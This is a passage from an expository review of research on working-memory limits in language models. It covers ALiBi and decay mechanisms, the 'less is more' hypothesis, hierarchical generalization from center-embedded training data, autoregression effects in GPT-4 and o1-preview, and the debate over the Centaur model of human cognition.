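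Small models may also lack the superhuman memory that the limit is supposed to remove. Oh and Linzen point out that transformers learn to copy from distant text only after considerable training, so the limit would take little away from a model that has not learned to do this. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether a memory limit would make a large model more human-like.

Small models are still useful for comparing mechanisms, because researchers can train dozens of them and change one thing at a time. But Bu and colleagues found that the ranking of the mechanisms changed with model size and training text, so testing one small model can't show which mechanism is best.

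A fair test on large models would need to control for weaker prediction, since Oh and Linzen cite evidence that less confident predictions improve the fit on their own. Researchers could take two copies of a model and raise their perplexity by the same amount, one by limiting its memory and the other by making its predictions less confident. If the fit improved only in the copy with limited memory, readers' forgetting would be a more likely explanation.

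### The "less is more" hypothesis

A memory limit might matter more for learning a language than for reading one. In 1990, the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn languages well partly because they can hold little in memory. In her account, a child who takes in only short stretches of speech has fewer possible patterns to consider and can find the basic ones first. Jeffrey Elman reported support for this in 1993. His recurrent network learned a simple artificial language better when its memory started small and grew.

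Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, tested the hypothesis on a four-layer transformer trained on 5 million words of speech to children. They started with a steep ALiBi slope and reduced it by 40 percent after each pass through the text:

m_t = m_0 × 0.6^t

The slope started at 1 and had fallen to about 0.01 by the tenth pass. The penalty at first left a word ten tokens away with less than 0.01 percent of its unnormalized weight, but by the end it left 90 percent.

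The researchers then gave the model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows the model's accuracy overall and in four of the 13 categories. "Filler–gap" covers sentences in which a word appears away from its usual place, as in "What did the student read?"

| Memory during training | Overall | Filler–gap | Words like "ever" | Ellipsis | Subject–verb agreement |
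|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.5% | 72.1% | 53.9% | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| Fixed limit | 56.8% | 74.7% | 54.4% | 71.4% | 49.9% |
| Limit relaxed over time | 62.2% | 93.6% | 85.0% | 43.1% | 50.0% |
| Limit tightened over time | 56.5% | 72.0% | 54.1% | 73.3% | 49.7% |

Relaxing the limit raised accuracy by almost six points. Tightening it, which imposed the limit late, made practically no difference, with scores within 0.2 points of the unlimited model's in every category. Models trained on Wikipedia text gave similar results.

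This supports the idea that early limits can help, but the models had learned little grammar. All four performed at chance on subject–verb agreement, one of the most basic rules of English. Large gains in a few categories raised the average, while accuracy on ellipsis fell by 30 points. In "Mark fixed one worn canal, and Roger fixed more", the reader has to recover the missing noun from the earlier clause, and Mita and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough memory from the start of training to learn this.

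Bu and colleagues tried the same schedule on their models and found no benefit from relaxing ALiBi. Relaxing a forgetting gate helped, and from the fourth pass onward the resulting model scored higher on grammar than any model with a fixed limit. The advantage of starting small seems to depend on the mechanism and the training text.

### Limits that stay in place

Other researchers have kept the limit fixed throughout training and still found that it improved grammar. In *Working Memory Constraints Scaffold Learning in Transformers under Data Scarcity*, Madhyastha and Adamcová (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 small with windows of four to nine tokens, based on classic estimates of how many items people can remember. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a larger set of sentence pairs. With 10 million words of training text, a five-token window raised accuracy from 60.9 to 67.6 percent. With 100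 million words, it raised accuracy only from 71.1 to 72.3 percent, and the seven-token window did slightly worse than no window. At this larger scale, every window lowered accuracy on ellipsis.

The windows also helped to predict human data in the smaller setting. Madhyastha and Adamcová combined eye movements, reading times and electrical brain responses for 1,725 sentences. With 10 million words, the best windowed models had nearly twice the ordinary model's gain in log-likelihood. This may not contradict Bu and colleagues' apparently opposite finding, because the windows in the two studies differ in reach. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so even a four-token window can carry information from 36 tokens back, which is longer than most sentences. In Bu and colleagues' models, the reach was between 2 and 16 tokens.

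Some of their other results cast doubt on forgetting as the cause. Their exponential-decay model raised grammar accuracy from 60.9 to 63.5 percent even though it used De Varda and Marelli's values, which do not distinguish recent words from distant ones. A bias toward the beginning and end of the text predicted the human data about as well as the best windows did, yet that bias starts out tiny, adding at most about 0.01 to a score in a text of 100 tokens. The ordinary model may have needed more training, since it went through the text only five times and Bu and colleagues consider even ten passes slightly few for small models of this kind.

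Thamma and Heilbron designed a better-controlled experiment. They trained ten pairs of small transformers. Both models in a pair had the same starting weights and saw the training text in the same order, but one had a fading memory. After computing the attention weights, they multiplied the weight of a token at distance d by a retention value:

retention(d) = 1 if d < E

retention(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα)) if d ≥ E

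Here n is the length of the context, α sets the strength of the decay, e is about 2.718, and E is the size of a buffer in which nothing fades. In a context of 256 tokens with E = 10 and α = 2, retention is perfect up to nine tokens back, then drops to 0.64 at ten tokens and 0.28 at fifty.

Without the buffer, fading memory made the models slightly worse at predicting text. They made spelling errors, apparently because many words consist of several tokens and the decay disrupted the links between them. With a ten-token buffer, the models predicted text slightly better than those with perfect memory. The table shows how the buffered models differed from their partners. The reading-time rows give changes in total log-likelihood gain, so negative numbers mean a worse fit.

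| Measure | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar accuracy (BLiMP) | +1.04 points | +2.30 points |
| Reading times for ten stories | −176 | −98 |
| Gaze durations for newspaper editorials | −17 | −18 |

The models' grammar improved, but their fit to reading times got worse, at both scales and for both kinds of reading data. All the differences were statistically significant. Grammar improved most clearly where the relevant words tend to be close together, as in subject–verb agreement.

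The usual explanations for why better models fit reading times worse do not apply here. The models were trained on at most 100 million words, which is no more than a person reads. The fit worsened most on rare words, but Thamma and Heilbron found no sign that their models underestimated reading times for those words the way large models do. They do not know what caused the decline.

### Why learning and reading come apart

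A limit can help a model learn without resembling human memory, because related words in ordinary text are usually close together. A model with a bias toward nearby words needs fewer examples to learn this pattern, but an ordinary transformer can learn it without the bias if it has enough text. This would explain why the advantage of the windows shrank between 10 million and 100 million words. Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to disappear at the scale of current large models, and think it might not appear at all for novels or computer code, where important links can be much longer.

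Grammar tests and reading times also measure different things. A grammar test checks whether a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability, by any margin. Reading times reflect how hard each word is for people, including difficulty caused by their own mistakes. A model with perfect agreement scores would always prefer "The key to the cabinets was rusty" to the version with "were". But if the plural "cabinets" didn't weaken that preference, the model would miss the interference that makes the wrong verb easier for people to read.

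In Bu and colleagues' comparison, relaxing the memory limits during training produced the best grammar scores, but none of the models trained this way fit reading times better than its fixed-limit counterpart by the end of training. The "less is more" hypothesis gives no reason to expect a better fit, because it concerns children, whose memory is still growing, while the reading times come mostly from adults, whose memory is limited but stable.

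Average reading times for ordinary text may also be a poor measure of whether a memory limit is human-like, because few of its sentences put much strain on memory. The clearest success for an artificial limit is Hahn and colleagues' experiment with nested sentences, in which GPT-2 reproduced the human pattern only after the researchers made it lose words. Researchers could run a similar test on the mechanisms that Bu and colleagues compared, using sentences that differ only in how similar their nouns are. If a model with stick-breaking attention was worse at predicting the verb when the nouns were similar, and human readers slowed down in the same sentences, that would be much better evidence of a shared limit than a small gain in predicting reading times averaged over a novel.

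## What do these findings predict about how models generalize?

An explanation of why language models resemble people should also predict when the two will differ. The table compares the three explanations' predictions for five changes with the results so far.

| Change | Distribution matching | Own memory limit | Own learning bias | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper nesting than the training text contains | Errors where the text has few examples | Errors grow with the number of competing words | Depends on which rule the bias favors | Errors grew with depth, but examples or reasoning removed most of them |
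| New artificial language with mixed word orders | Each order as common as in the examples | Drift toward orders that strain memory less | Drift toward the order that is easiest to learn | Recurrent networks drifted toward short phrases first; transformers showed no preference for short dependencies |
| More capable model | Closer match to text, not to readers' difficulty | Errors persist unless the limit loosens | Bias matters less as training text grows | GPT-5 handled double nesting almost perfectly; larger models fit most English reading times worse |
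| Altered training data | Preference follows the text | Errors under load remain | Preference survives without direct examples | Short-first preference vanished when the text opposed it; modifier order survived without direct examples |
| Altered architecture | Little change if models predict text equally well | Less interference, fewer errors | Speed of learning changes, mostly with little text | Memory limits often helped small models learn grammar but rarely improved their fit to reading times |

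Distribution matching does best overall, but its prediction about deeper nesting is vague because two rules can fit the same training text perfectly and still give different answers for new kinds of sentences. To predict how a model will handle those sentences, researchers need to know which rule it learned.

### How center embedding affects the rule a model learns

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or the hierarchical rule of English, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data.

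The linear rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule turns it into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The researchers used sentences like this to find out which rule each model had learned.

Center-embedded sentences in the training questions would have given the answer away, so they went into a second task instead, in which the model only had to repeat the statements it read. Some of these statements were center-embedded, and others were right-branching, with the extra clause at the end.

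Fifty models trained on each set of data, starting from different random values. No model learned the hierarchical rule without center-embedded statements, but the models strongly favored it when all the statements were center-embedded. What they learned from repeating statements changed how they formed questions.

Small changes in the mixture had large effects. Making 1 percent of the statements right-branching greatly reduced the chance that a model would learn the hierarchical rule. Models consistently learned the linear rule when 99 percent of the statements were right-branching and 1 percent were center-embedded, but followed neither rule when all were right-branching.

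Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to how well neighboring words predict the verb. In a right-branching sentence, the subject is usually close to its verb, so a model can predict the verb from the last word or two. When a clause of varying length separates them, this strategy is unreliable and tracking the sentence's structure works better.

They found a similar effect when models changed past-tense sentences to the present. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should become "smiles" to agree with "zebra", but a linear rule would make it agree with "peacocks". When 5 percent of the training sentences were center-embedded, most models did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences like this one. As the share rose to 50 percent, most models learned the correct rule.

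Center-embedded sentences also put more strain on human memory, but they probably helped because of what they revealed about structure, not because of that strain. In the tense task, subject relative clauses, such as "the keys that unlock the cabinet", had a stronger effect than the harder object relative clauses, such as "the keys that the bear uses". In the question task, the two types worked equally well.

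### Predicting generalization from training data

Every model in these experiments scored 100 percent on new sentences of the familiar kind, whichever rule it had learned. A high score on text like the training text is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar structures.

Knowing the training data isn't always enough either. With mixed data, some models learned the hierarchical rule and others the linear one, although only their random starting points and the order of the examples differed. Many never settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by testing each model on the unfamiliar sentences every 2,000 training steps:

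instability = (1/T) × Σ |accuracy at test t − accuracy at test t − 1|

Here T is the number of tests. A model that stays at 100 percent has an instability of 0, and one that alternates between 20 and 80 percent from one test to the next has an instability of 60 points. In the question task, the models that became stable ended at either 100 percent or 0, so a group of them could average 50 percent even though no model in it scored 50 percent.

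The variety of sentence structures also affected whether models learned the hierarchical rule. When the center-embedded statements had fewer than 5 different structures, models memorized those structures and did not apply the rule to very different ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably learned the rule.

These results help reconcile earlier studies that Qin and colleagues describe. Petty and Frank concluded in 2021 that transformers generalize linearly, but Murty and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers could learn the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had mastered the familiar sentences. Qin and colleagues attribute this delay to competition between the parts of the training data that favor each rule.

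The exact percentages won't apply to large language models, because these networks had at most six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, and ordinary text is far more varied. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found that transformers did generalize hierarchically when they learned from large amounts of natural text before the question task.

The experiments suggest how a model could exceed the memory limits of the people who wrote its training text. Writers avoid deep nesting, but they often put a single clause inside another, and that was enough to teach these models a structural rule. A model that learned such a rule well might apply it to sentences nested too deeply for people to follow. Qin and colleagues tested the rule on new kinds of sentences but not on deeper nesting, so this remains a prediction.

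### Errors that come from predicting text

Even a model that has learned the right rule may apply it less reliably to unusual text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) trace this problem to training models on autoregression, the task of predicting each word from the words before it. They argue that a system shaped by one task keeps traces of it when it is used for another, much as people get back pain partly because the mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs.

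They predict that models will do better when a task is common in internet text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. The probability of the input should matter too, but less. Bayes' rule shows why the probability of the answer matters:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When a task has only one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher, P(input | output) should be zero for every wrong answer. P(output), the probability of the answer as ordinary text, should then make no difference. But a trained network only estimates these probabilities, so it can give wrong answers a P(input | output) above zero. Suppose P(input | output) is nine times higher for the correct answer than for a wrong one, but P(output) is 20 times higher for the wrong answer (invented figures). The model will then favor the wrong answer by 20 to 9.

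In their tests, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely series of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 percent.

These comparisons don't rule out a memory limit, because people also remember ordinary sentences better than jumbled words. Comparing common and rare versions of a task is more informative. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. When the same sentence was shifted 12 places, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The message and the procedure are equally long in both versions, but the 13-place cipher is over 100 times more common online.

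McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks and unlikely answers are harder for models, not that models can't handle them. This fits the results for nested sentences, where models usually did better when the events were plausible. But Madhusudan and colleagues found that plausibility lowered accuracy on questions about the actions that resulted from an event, perhaps because a familiar scene suggests consequences that the sentence doesn't mention.

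### Reasoning models

Training a model to reason might make it less sensitive to the probability of text, but it did not remove that sensitivity in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1-preview was much better at rare tasks than older models, though its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

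On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. The researchers suspected the tests had become too easy, so they made some harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

The length of the model's reasoning also differed between tasks on which its accuracy was nearly the same. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words (100 and 99.9 percent), but it used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task. When a model gets nearly everything right, researchers can use the length of its reasoning to identify which tasks are still harder for it, much as they use reading times with people.

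Evidence from later models also suggests that reasoning weakens these effects. Reasoning removed most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's advantage on plausible sentences with deep nesting, and the remaining difference could be due to chance, because Madhusudan and colleagues ran each reasoning model only once per question. o1-preview dates from 2024, so its accuracy is a poor guide to current models. The sensitivity to probability may last longer, because a model also generates its reasoning by predicting text, as McCoy and colleagues point out.

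### Centaur and the difference between fit and mechanism

Developers can also train a model directly on human behavior. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) described 160 psychology experiments in words, covering memory, learning and decision-making. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which they called Centaur, to predict more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 participants.

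The table shows how well Centaur predicted choices that were not in its training data. The figures are the average negative log-likelihood per choice, so lower is better. The comparison models are the original Llama and models that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
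| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

With natural logarithms, Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the experiments that Binz and colleagues compared. It also did well when it made a whole series of choices itself, earning an average of 54.1 points in a task about exploring uncertain options, compared with 52.8 for people.

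Centaur's success with new tasks is better evidence of generalization than its success with new participants. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a model with only 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur on new participants, but that larger models still did better on experiments that were not used in training.

### Digit span and other tests by critics

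Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted people's performance on digit span, a test of how many digits a person can repeat, better than an existing model did. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues then gave Centaur longer lists. People typically manage about seven digits, but Peters (2025) reports in *Large-scale models* that Centaur could repeat lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, and that when it failed, it lost the whole list. Bowers (2025) reports that it sometimes repeated 256 digits without an error.

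Centaur had therefore learned to predict human memory errors without acquiring the limit that causes them. A model with a memory limit and a model that has learned how often people fail can make the same predictions within the range of the original experiments, but their predictions differ on longer lists. Similarly, a good fit to reading times does not by itself show that a model shares human memory limits.

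In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, which reports these tests, Bowers and colleagues also object that successful prediction is not an explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar argument, calling Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), Centaur reads a story about a participant and predicts how it continues, rather than taking part in the experiments itself.

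Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses task instructions. They chose four tasks on which it had done especially well and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four. When given only the sequence of past choices, it did so on two.

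Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns instead of understanding the instructions. Their results show that past choices carry a lot of information, but the instruction to choose J is a weak test of understanding. The text still contained choices of other letters, so a reader who understood the instruction could see that the participant was ignoring it. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, which suggests it used them to some extent.

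Critics also dispute whether the behavior Centaur generates on its own is human-like. Binz and colleagues found human-like patterns in the three tasks they simulated, but Musslick (2025) reports that Centaur's choices diverge from human data.

Marcel Binz defended Centaur in The New York Times (2025). In one experiment, the model predicted human players' moves with 64 percent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 percent, and people had shown the same difference. Binz took this as a sign that Centaur had learned something important about human cognition. The result does show that Centaur learned patterns specific to people, but a model could learn those from human choices without sharing the processes behind them. Binz and colleagues had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's critique when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*.

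Part of the disagreement is about what Centaur is for. For Binz and colleagues, a model that predicts behavior is a first step toward a theory of cognition. Such a model can be useful for planning experiments even if it works differently from a person, as long as researchers rely on it only within the range where they have checked it.

### When human difficulty is a useful guide

Human difficulty with a sentence is most useful for predicting a model's errors when it comes from expectations that people and models could both learn from text. This is probably the case for sentences with implausible events or misleading openings, especially with smaller models and models that answer without reasoning. Even then, human results predict which sentences will be harder for a model better than they predict how many errors it will make.

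These findings are a poor guide to how models will perform on tasks that people find hard because they have to remember a lot. *CogBattery* (2026) compared people with 54 models on digit lists. The models correctly repeated 75 percent of nine-digit lists, while people managed 33 percent. But when repeating three digits backward, people got 96 percent right and the models 61 percent. Someone who predicted the models' performance from people's would underestimate them on the long lists and overestimate them on the short backward ones.

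Models therefore also need to be tested on tasks that people find easy, particularly tasks that are rare in text or have unlikely answers. A person who can decode one letter-shift cipher can usually decode another, but it was not safe to assume the same of GPT-4.

A model that fails on a nested sentence may succeed after seeing a few examples or with more reasoning, so developers should test it with the prompts and reasoning settings they plan to use. Those training a new model should also test models from several training runs on structures missing from the training data.

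Researchers can find out why a model fails by changing one possible cause at a time. If the errors disappear when researchers make the answer more probable without shortening the text, the model was probably relying on the statistics of language. They can test for interference by varying how similar the nouns are, and for a human-like limit on capacity by using much longer lists.
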